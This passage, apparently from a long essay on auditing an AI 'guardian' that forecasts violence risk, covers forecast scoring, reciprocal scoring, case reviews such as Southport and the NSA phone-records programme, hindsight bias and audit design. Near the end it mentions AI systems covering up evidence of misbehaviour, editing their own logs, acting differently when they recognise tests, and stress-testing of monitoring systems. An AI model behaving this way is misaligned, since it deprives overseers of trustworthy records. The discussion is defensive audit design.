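*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports early results from a similar test of AI systems, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Freeciv* experiments. The researchers tried two changes to games saved at turn 60, giving an empire a new form of government and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models they examined scored slightly better when they took the change into account. As a control, the researchers gave one model the same conditional wording without a real change, and its score hardly moved, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

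The models were poor at long-range forecasts even without a change. For questions 210 turns ahead, their average Brier score was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. In a related analysis of the longest ranges, about half of the treasury values fell below the model's 10th-percentile forecast. A guardian that underestimated tail risks this badly would be dangerous. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so current models may do much better. Lee and colleagues caution that the game's opponents follow fixed rules, so the skill may not transfer to worlds where adversaries adapt.

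### Predicting another panel's answer

Outside a game, no one can look up the right answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters against one another instead. Two teams with strong track records work separately on the same question, and each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other team's median. For a guardian, the question might be how likely a man would have been to attack someone if the police had stayed away.

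Accurate people who expect each other to be accurate may converge on the truth, as hoped, but they could also converge on another answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If they all say zero without doing any work, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true if they all say 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling.

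The method rules out lazy answers only if at least one forecaster, say Anna, always does the work. The others, Bob and Charlie, have to know that someone like this is taking part, and everyone has to expect that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too.

A second model shows when honesty pays. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's answer and f̄ the average answer of the others. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so her payoff is

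−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − the cost of her effort

Her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say:

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, her best guess of the others' answers is also her best guess of the truth, so she reports it honestly. Suppose instead she has noticed that the guardian's files exaggerate risk. She thinks the man's risk was 2% but expects everyone else to say 10%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, her best answer is (2 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 9.2%. A larger prize makes her work harder, but it also makes her more reluctant to disagree.

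Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions with known answers, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York on a date a few weeks away. After exclusions, 1,284 people took part, randomly divided into three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy, those in the second for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, and those in the third by lottery. The figures are standardised errors, so lower is better.

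| Reward | Median error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier scoring) | −0.53 |
| Matching the panel (reciprocal scoring) | −0.52 |
| Lottery, with no reward for accuracy | −0.34 |

The difference between the first two groups was well within chance. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). People who tried to match a good panel did nearly as well as people who tried to be right. But the researchers also scored that panel against reality, which gave its members a strong reason to find the correct answer. A panel estimating what a man would have done without a police visit can't be scored that way, because nobody can observe what he would have done.

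A second study, in August 2020, was closer to the guardian's problem. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year without any sudden change of policy, and under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. A federal mask mandate, for example, lowered the median forecast from 285,000 deaths to 255,000. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

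Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. In both, contact tracing and bans on large gatherings had relatively little effect. The forecasters had rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the forecasters had a stricter order in mind than most American states imposed. These comparisons test only how the policies rank. For a guardian, the size of the effect matters more, since a 10% risk and a 2% risk may call for different decisions.

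The forecasts without a policy change were the only ones anybody could check directly, and they were far too low. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, a third more than the median forecast. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the forecasters gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, but that the difference averaged only 15%. Seven gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

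### When every panel reads the same file

Agreement between panels is good evidence only if they could have reached different answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander writes that he wouldn't have been too impressed if the forecasters had matched the best academic study of COVID policies, because they could have recognized it as the best study and copied its results.

Karger and colleagues use large teams to guard against missing information. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a useful fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has found the fact can assume that the other team has too, and use it. This works for pandemic policy, where the evidence is public. But most of the evidence about a guardian's intervention may come from the guardian itself. If its file leaves out a message in which the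 man says he was joking, each person's chance of finding it is zero, so a larger team doesn't help.

If ten panels read only the farmer's half of the conversation in the Brazilian case, they might all put the risk at 40%. Their agreement would show how alarming the file looks to careful readers, but it would be weak evidence of how dangerous the man was. If the panels also saw the guardian's own forecast, they might agree only because each expected the others to stay close to it.

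The choice of comparison cases can have a similar effect. Psychologists have found that showing people different comparisons can push their judgements about a policy in opposite directions, and that people choose comparisons this way to persuade others. A guardian that attached to each file five similar cases that had all ended in murder could influence every panel without making a false statement.

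Auditors could therefore give the panels different evidence. One might read the guardian's summary, another the complete raw records, and a third only what investigators had gathered without the guardian's help. If the first panel puts the risk at 10% and the other two put it at 2%, the summary probably overstates the risk. If all three say 10%, their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among three panels that read the same summary, although they may still share mistaken beliefs about how often threats lead to violence.

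### Patients whose treatment stopped

Doctors may share such beliefs about patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 of these patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could see whether the brain would have recovered, because doctors had limited treatment or something else, such as organ failure, had intervened.

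Three to five experts read an anonymised summary of each of those 1,429 cases. They estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. The researchers treat these answers as expert beliefs, not as true outcomes. They then trained several models to predict recovery, two of which show the difficulty:

| | Trained only on known outcomes | Trained to agree closely with the experts |
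|---|---|---|
| Chance of rating a patient who recovered above one who didn't | 88% | 88% |
| Brier score on known outcomes | 0.116 | 0.407 |
| Average distance from the experts' estimates on unseen outcomes | 41 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The two models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, so an auditor who checked only that would have thought them interchangeable. For patients whose outcomes nobody saw, one model's estimates were typically about 40 points away from the experts' estimates, while the other's were close. The closer model matched the experts partly because it gave nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who did recover.

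The experts may well be right about the unseen cases. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, so a model trained only on them will probably overestimate recovery among patients whose doctors stopped treatment. But the experts could also be too pessimistic. They have much the same training as those doctors, and much of their experience comes from hospitals where such patients die after treatment stops. If the profession underestimates recovery, several experts will tend to make the same mistake.

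### Testing the estimators

Auditors should test each of these methods on cases with known outcomes before relying on it where the outcome can't be observed. For example, they could mix alerts on which no one acted with alerts on which the guardian did, and ask a panel to forecast what would happen in each case without action. They would score only the forecasts for alerts on which no one acted. Every file should end at the moment of decision, so that the panel can't tell which alerts were acted on. This also keeps hindsight from affecting the forecasts, since people's guesses about what would have happened tend to be drawn towards what did happen.

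Fifty randomly withheld alerts, as in the earlier example, would give the auditors an estimate of the average risk without a panel. A panel is worth paying for only if it can tell the dangerous cases from the rest. In the earlier example of the people who had bought bomb-making materials, a panel that gave the buyers 82% and everyone else 2% would have an expected Brier score of 0.032, compared with 0.090 for one that said 10% every time. Fifty cases would usually be enough to show the difference. The better panel could then narrow the limits on how many of the other interventions were needed.

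Selective labels can distort this test too. For example, auditors could test the experts in the coma study on patients whose treatment continued, but those patients probably had better prospects from the start. Patients at hospitals that rarely withdraw life support would provide a fairer test.

For the worst threats there may be no untreated cases, so auditors have to rely on simulations. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same starting position many times with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against the share of replays in which the event occurs. If harm follows in 20 of 1,000 replays, auditors can say that a 10% forecast was wrong for that one case. They could never say this about a real case, because it happens only once.

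It is uncertain how far success in a simulation carries over to reality. Encouragingly, the superforecasters had earned their reputation on world politics and still did best in the FOCUS games. But the psychologist Don Moore, who had worked with them on an earlier project, told Quartz that he remained sceptical that their lessons would generalise. The problem is worse for a plot to release an engineered virus. Epidemiologists can simulate how the virus would spread, but a programmer has to decide how often the simulated plotters lose their nerve, quarrel or give up. A panel that did well in this simulation would show that it could work out the consequences of the programmer's assumptions about plotters, which may be wrong in the same way as the guardian's.

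## What can an inquiry board find out afterwards?

An inquiry board can demand records beyond the file a forecasting panel receives, question the officials who made the decision and ask the police what they found in the man's flat. It may learn facts that a score doesn't contain, such as that he had a working bomb, that someone else was about to stop him anyway, or that the operator ignored contrary evidence.

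### Twelve claimed successes

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. To defend the programme, intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which it or a related one had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of the cases involved the telephone records.

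The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examines those twelve. The Board's five members, from both parties, read classified files, watched a demonstration at the NSA and sent follow-up questions. They let the agencies correct the facts in a draft, but didn't show them the conclusions. In each case they asked what the telephone records had contributed, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of value, and a case could count under more than one:

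| What the telephone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

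The best-known case was a plot to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009, the NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned he was being watched and flew home, and agents then found bomb components in Queens. He later admitted the plot, so there is unusually good evidence that somebody needed to stop him. But the only concrete contribution from the telephone records was a number used by one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about and didn't arrest until January 2010.

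In five other cases, the records only repeated what the FBI had found out by other means. They arguably identified just one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated even him before, and his number had already come up in other investigations. Officials' public statements had given the impression that the programme was important to his case, but a federal appeals court that had read the classified file rejected that impression in 2020.

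The Board asked whether investigators would have got the same information without this particular tool. That is a narrower question than whether an attack would have happened, and dated documents can often answer it. If the police were already outside a man's door when a guardian raised its alert, the alert wasn't needed, whatever the man was planning. The agencies had picked the twelve cases themselves, presumably because they were among the best, so a poor result on them is more damaging than one on a random sample would be.

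Some officials replied that the programme was like a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet. The Board pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three real attempts, on the subway, on an airliner on Christmas Day and in Times Square. These misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because a programme with a 63% chance of detecting each plot would still miss all three about 5% of the time. And if the records were decisive once every twenty years on average, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no such case in seven years. The Board's account of the past is therefore much better supported than its prediction that the programme would add little in future.

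Two of the five members refused to recommend closing the programme. Rachel Brand argued that the value of a preventive programme might not appear until the next large plot, when analysts would need old records within minutes. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought her colleagues gave too much weight to foiled attacks and too little to ranking leads and ruling out false ones. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. The members had all seen the same evidence and differed mainly on whether a programme that had not yet proved its value should continue, which no investigation of the twelve cases could settle. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

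### A vaccine for an epidemic that never came

Early in 1976, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Experts feared it might be as deadly as the influenza of 1918, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country before December. Vaccinations began on October 1, but the feared epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme on December 16, after more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated, because they had found signs that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and occasionally fatal condition.

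Here, unusually, the counterfactual outcome is fairly clear. The virus had shown no sign of spreading in the months before the first injection, and it didn't spread later among the roughly four in five Americans who went unvaccinated, so the programme wasn't needed. Whether it was justified is harder to judge. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned a study that bears on that question, although his aim was to learn lessons for next time, not to assign blame.

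Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decisions from official files, press reports and interviews. For each important meeting, they tried to get at least three accounts, and preferably five. They concluded in a closing chapter, *Reflections*, that without manifest danger, "all-out action was a mistake". David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine almost at once, but doctors could have waited to inject it until there was a second outbreak of a specified size.

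Waiting could have been the better choice even if the vaccine's side effects were less dangerous than the threat. Neustadt and Fineberg put the vaccine's death rate at about one in two million, which would have meant around 110 deaths if everyone had received it. If an epidemic like that of 1918 would have killed half a million Americans, even a 1% chance of one meant 5,000 expected deaths. Vaccinating everybody was therefore easy to defend as an alternative to doing nothing, provided that the vaccine worked. But it was better than stockpiling the vaccine only if waiting would have led to more deaths.

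On that point the study relies on critics of the programme, who claimed afterwards that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak. This may be optimistic. In the autumn of 1918, most influenza deaths in American cities occurred within about two months, so many people might have died before they were vaccinated.

Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism of how officials handled uncertainty is more convincing. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of an epidemic. The official position was that one was possible, "with probability unknown". A quiet spring and summer should have lowered the estimate, but because officials had never made one, Ford had no grounds for changing course. One of Sencer's outside advisers had in effect asked the right question beforehand: what evidence would make us change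 the plan, and what would we change it to? A guardian could record its answer to this question alongside each forecast.

If an epidemic had come, the same decision would have looked heroic. Neustadt and Fineberg partly guarded against judging the decision by its outcome by considering how their alternative, stockpiling, would have worked with or without an epidemic. They argue that it would have served the country well even if there had been another outbreak. They also admit that they chose among conflicting memories "with the benefit of hindsight".

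### Southport

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls and wounded eight other children and two adults at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Michigan Public's *U.K. inquiry lays bare 'catastrophic' missed chances before stabbings at dance class* (2026) reports that Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, led a nine-week public inquiry and issued 763 pages of findings, concluding that the attack "could and should have been prevented".

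The boy's school had referred him three times between 2019 and 2021 to Prevent, the British programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Counter-terrorism police closed all three referrals without sending him to Channel, a scheme in which several agencies discuss a case and can offer the person a mentor. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to Parliament as Home Secretary, Mahmood said the police had considered him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology. This went against the guidance at the time, though she added that the thresholds were unclear. The police also considered each referral separately, so nobody judged what the three meant together.

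The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) traces the danger back to December 11, 2019, when the attacker, then 13, took weapons to his former school intending to kill a particular pupil. When he couldn't reach that pupil, he attacked another at random. Fulford believes this put the risk beyond doubt. But the agencies kept passing the case to one another, lost track of its history and excused the boy's violence as a result of his autism.

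The most important missed chance came on March 17, 2022. Police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two probationary constables who dealt with him knew very little about his past, and he went home. Fulford concludes that officers who understood the history would have arrested him and "in all probability" searched the house, where they would have found seeds for making the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda manual on his computer.

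This is about as good as evidence gets for a counterfactual that depends on human behaviour. Fulford knows what was in the house and what the police normally do with people who carry knives and say they want to use them. What would have followed is less certain, because the attack came 28 months later. If an arrest, a search, a serious charge and then close enough control until July 2024 each had a 90% chance of following from the step before, the chance of all four would be 66%. But the agencies had many other opportunities, and Fulford does not rely on any single one when he judges it "highly likely" that proper arrangements from December 2019 onwards would have prevented the attack.

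Fulford expresses no such doubt about the parents. In the final week, they knew that their son was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone. He finds that if they had told the authorities, the boy would have been in custody or care and the attack would not have happened. This finding covers only a few days, so it requires far fewer assumptions than a prediction about the next few years.

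Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, is more cautious about a similar failure. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, had entered Channel after a referral in 2014. He met his mentor once and concealed his real beliefs, and nobody arranged the further meetings that the police had commissioned. Anderson says it is not certain that better handling would have revealed how radical Ali had become, let alone prevented a murder years later. A search in the Southport case would have found poison ingredients, whereas a mentor would have had to find out what Ali was thinking and then change his mind.

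### Can a judge forget the outcome?

When he presented his findings, Fulford said that he was "putting out of mind the so called benefits of hindsight", according to The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*. Experiments suggest that hindsight is very hard to put out of mind.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers. Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a substantial average shift of about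 0.6 standard deviations.

In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and a majority called the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference. On an inquiry board, most of the second group would have condemned a decision that most of the first group would have made.

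Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham's 1991 review of 122 studies found that hindsight bias was small on average, and smaller when people learned that an event had not happened than when they learned that it had. If this holds for inquiries, hindsight will distort an inquiry into a missed attack more than one into a case where no attack happened.

A forecast register would help, because a board could look up the original estimate of 2% instead of trying to imagine it. But people judge decisions by their results even when they know the probabilities. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better if the patient lived than if he died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both cases. Sriraj Aiyer and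 colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people in 2023 and found a stronger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcomes are still relevant to some of what a board must decide. Suppose its members think a certain kind of case is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 20% risk of attack. If they then learn that one such case ended in an attack, the probability that the risk was 20% rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. The attack is good evidence that the forecast was too low, but it does not follow that the forecaster should have known this beforehand.

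### Boards see the disasters

According to the Home Office's *Prevent learning review* page, officials hold such a review when someone with past involvement in Prevent commits a terrorist attack or serious violence. A closed referral followed by no such violence does not qualify, and an intervention against a harmless teenager usually doesn't either. The telephone-records review examined claimed successes, and Neustadt and Fineberg examined a needless prevention, but a huge leak prompted the first study and a dangerous side effect prompted the second.

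Suppose that a guardian leaves 10,000 near-alerts alone in a year and ten of them end in an attack. A board studies those ten and finds that officials missed an obvious warning sign in nine. The natural recommendation is to act whenever that sign appears. Whether this is wise depends on the 9,990 files that the board never opened:

| Share of the quiet files with the same sign | Quiet files with the sign | Risk of attack when the sign is present |
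|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,994 | 0.15% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% |

In the first row, the sign is nearly useless because acting on it would mean about 6,000 interventions to reach nine attackers. In the second row, ignoring it looks indefensible, yet the ten disaster files are identical in both. Fulford could fairly reply that it must be rare for a boy who has taken weapons to a school to kill someone to be found later with a knife and say he wants to use it. That is very likely true, but a count would show how rare, and it would be even more useful for weaker signs such as an interest in school shootings.

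Without such counts, reviews mostly push toward more intervention. Mahmood told Parliament that a senior official must now approve the closing of a repeat Prevent case, but she mentioned no equivalent check on keeping one open. The government agreed with all 67 of Fulford's recommendations in July, according to govdiff (2026), a site that logs changes to official web pages. The Canary reports that Prevent is on course to receive more than 10,000 referrals in 2026, a third more than in 2024, and that a senior police officer has called the scheme overwhelmed. If so, each case will get less attention, which was part of what went wrong in Southport. OpenAI was under similar pressure when it lowered its threshold for referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

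The pressure can reverse when an intervention causes the scandal. Brand borrowed the phrase "timidity and aggression" for the cycle in which the public blames intelligence agencies after an attack for doing too little and after a leak for doing too much. In both phases, one conspicuous case determines the policy for thousands of others.

### A fairer way to review cases

The simplest remedy is to draw cases at random from everything the guardian did. If a board examines 100 of 1,000 interventions and finds 30 unjustified, the true share is probably between about 21% and 39%. That is precise enough to act on, and the operator can't improve the result by choosing which cases the board sees. Someone independent of the operator has to draw the sample, and the board should add cases from the harshest interventions, which a small sample might miss.

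Medical researchers have done this on a large scale. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, doctors and other reviewers examined a random sample of about 30,000 hospital records from New York State to find out how often treatment injured patients. The nearest equivalent in security work is less rigorous. After finding serious errors in the FBI's applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, the Justice Department's inspector general looked at 29 other applications in 2020. The supporting files for four were missing, and he found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all the other 25. The department later judged almost all the errors immaterial. The inspector general chose the applications by judgement rather than at random, and he checked whether the statements had support, not whether the surveillance was needed.

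Regular sampling requires a permanent board, which is easy to disable. Every seat on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was empty from January 2008 until August 2012. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

A second remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers, because knowing it can change how they judge the care. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases of injury, changing only whether the injury was described as temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The outcome influenced these reviewers even though they were specialists judging their own field.

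A clerk could remove everything dated after the guardian's decision from each file, as for the forecasting panels. The clerk has to follow a fixed rule, because one who knows that a man went on to kill someone may keep every remark that sounds ominous. The register makes this easier, since it records which evidence the guardian relied on and when. The method fails for famous cases. Any British reviewer would recognise a boy with a knife on a bus near Southport, so hiding outcomes is most useful for little-known cases.

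Mixing in untreated cases, as in the test of those panels, deals with both hindsight and the missing denominator, as long as reviewers don't know which alerts ended in harm. Radiologists have tried this with breast cancers that appeared between two screenings. Solveig Hofvind and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of these cancers that reviewers classed as "missed" on the earlier X-ray depended heavily on the review's design. Reviewers who saw the X-rays mixed with those of healthy women, without being told which were which, found fewer misses than reviewers who knew every woman had developed cancer.

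No public inquiry into an attack seems to have used either method. British officials have taken a small step towards doing so. Mahmood said that, since Southport, the Home Office and the police had reviewed past Prevent cases to check whether officers had handled similar ones correctly and whether the risk had changed. If they also counted how many of those people had gone on to hurt anyone, they would have part of the missing denominator. The inquiry's second phase began on July 8, 2026, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026), and covers the state's general arrangements for people fixated on violence, so Fulford could ask for the files of people who looked as dangerous as this boy and never attacked anyone.

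Finally, the board should grade justification and need on separate forms, in that order. On the first form, reviewers who don't know the outcome state what risk the evidence supported and whether the intervention was proportionate to it. They learn what happened and what the police found only after signing the first form. Anderson applied part of this principle when he wrote that any judgement of individual officers must use the standards and guidance of the time, although he, like everyone else, knew what had happened in Southport.

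The second form needs "unknown" as a possible answer. Zazi's bomb components and his confession are strong evidence that he would have gone ahead. If the police find that a man had a broken leg, no weapon and no money to buy one, that is strong evidence that he wouldn't have. Most cases will fall between these extremes. Suppose the board draws 100 cases in which the guardian acted and no harm followed. It finds strong evidence that the intervention was needed in six and strong evidence that it wasn't in 40, and can't decide on the other 54. On the board's evidence alone, the share of needed interventions among the hundred is between 6% and 60%.

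If the auditors have also withheld some interventions at random, they can compare the board's findings with the limits calculated for the thousand alerts. With a true no-action rate of 10%, between 8.2% and 10.2% of the quiet cases needed the intervention. The board's six clear cases of need fit that range well, so the interventions in most of the 54 undecided cases were probably unnecessary. With a true rate of 2%, at most about 2% of the quiet cases needed the intervention, and the chance of finding six or more of them in a random hundred is less than 2%. The auditors would then have to ask whether the withheld cases had been unusually mild, or whether the board had been too quick to believe that people with frightening files would have carried out their plans.

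## How could the guardian bias its audit, and what must auditors be able to see?

Every audit design so far relies on records, and the guardian or its operator produces most of them. These records can mislead even if nobody intends them to, because someone has to decide which forecasts to count, how to word them and how to find out what happened. Five problems matter most:

| How the record can mislead | Main safeguard |
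|---|---|
| Many easy forecasts hide a few bad ones | Separate scores for alerts that led to action |
| The forecast event is vague | Questions and judging rules written by outsiders |
| The threshold for an alert changes | Complete logs, including forecasts too low to count as alerts |
| The intervention covers everyone, so no comparable case is left alone | Cases or places sampled by the auditors for later treatment |
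| The guardian controls the evidence or the outcome records | Raw files for cases the auditors pick, and independent collection of outcomes |

### A tenfold error in a calibrated record

Suppose a guardian registers 10,000 forecasts in a year and gives each event a 10% probability. Nine thousand are routine, such as whether a man on bail will miss his court date, and 10% of those events happen. The other thousand are alerts about planned attacks. No one acts on these alerts, so their outcomes can be observed, and only 1% end in harm.

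| | Forecasts | Events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| Alerts | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Together | 10,000 | 910 | 9.1% |

The guardian has overstated the danger tenfold in the only forecasts that would send police to someone's home. It still looks well calibrated, because the operator can truthfully report that events the guardian forecast at 10% happened 9.1% of the time.

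A careful statistician would notice that 910 events is three standard deviations below the expected 1,000, but she would conclude that the guardian exaggerates by about a tenth, which seems minor. If the routine events had happened 11% of the time, the total would have been 990 + 10 = 1,000, and the pooled record would have looked perfect.

The guardian's alerts look more accurate than its routine forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.018 compared with 0.090, because it is easy to score well on events that hardly ever happen. If the guardian had honestly stated 1% for every alert, its overall score would have improved only from 0.0828 to 0.0820.

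Scoring the alerts separately exposes the error. Even with a hundred alerts, the chance of seeing at most one harm would be about 1 in 3,000 if the 10% forecasts were right. The auditors have to fix the categories in advance, or the operator could move embarrassing alerts in with the court dates. Alerts that led to action also need their own row. If the guardian acts on all thousand alerts, the auditors should enter "none observed" for the rate of harm without action, so the operator can't cite the court dates instead.

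Outsiders should also choose the questions, for example by demanding forecasts on a random sample of files. An operator that chooses its own questions can add easy ones until the overall figure looks good.

### Vague events and moving thresholds

Suppose an alert gives each of a thousand men a 10% chance of committing "serious violence". The police leave them alone, and ten attack someone with a weapon while another 90 get into a fist fight. If the person judging the outcomes counts fist fights as serious violence, the forecast was exactly right. But the police would have intervened to prevent armed attacks, which only 1% of the men committed. The forecast should therefore be scored on the same event whose harm the operator uses to justify intervening.

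Lowering the alert threshold can make a guardian look better without improving it. Suppose the guardian acts on 1,000 alerts in its first year, and 20 end in harm anyway, a rate of 2%. The operator then lowers the threshold, and in the second year the guardian acts on 1,000 alerts like the first year's, with 20 harms, and on 2,000 milder ones, with four. The rate falls to 24 in 3,000, or 0.8%, and the operator can report a 60% drop in the rate of harm after intervention.

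Auditors could discover this by applying the old threshold to the second year's cases. To do that, they need every forecast the guardian made, a dated copy of every threshold, and a record of every change to the model. The model changes matter because an upgrade that raises everybody's forecast has the same effect as a lower threshold.

Operators can have good reasons to revise a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

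An operator that reports only which side of a threshold a number falls on can also hide how close it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in its private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, a guardian that reports only "below 5%" could mean 4.9% or 0.01%.

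### Control over the evidence

Suppose the guardian is worried about 30 members of an online group and has the platform shut down the whole group of 3,000. This may be sensible, but it leaves no similar members untouched for auditors to compare with the 30. A guardian judged on its record has an extra reason to prefer broad measures, because no untouched case can then show that its forecast was wrong.

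Auditors can keep a comparison group by choosing at random which groups or towns get the measure first. The staggered start of breast screening in England and Wales gave researchers a similar comparison. The evidence is weaker if people in the towns still waiting hear about the measure and change their behaviour. For severe threats, the delay raises the same objection as any other deliberate withholding.

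A guardian that controls the outcome records can make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose 4% of people commit an assault whether or not the police visit them. The guardian closely watches the people who weren't visited and finds every assault, but for those who were visited it only searches the news and finds half. Its records then show an assault rate of 4% without a visit and 2% with one. An independent body should look up both groups in the same court, hospital and death records, without knowing who received a visit.

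The auditors also have to trust the logs of what the guardian did. In a post of October 6, 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record these systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure. A guardian should therefore be unable to edit or switch off its own logs. Committing to all forecasts in advance prevents later changes to them, but it can't reveal actions missing from the log.

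Auditors also should not accept the operator's description of its logging system. Later that month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving models. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in the spring.

A guardian might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Auditors should therefore make their test files look like real ones and mix them in with the real files.

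### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

No one audits a full-scale guardian yet, but in late 2026 AI companies are beginning to let outside evaluators work inside them. The terms of these arrangements show how much access a powerful developer will grant voluntarily.

METR's evaluators started with much less information. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave them drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

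In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

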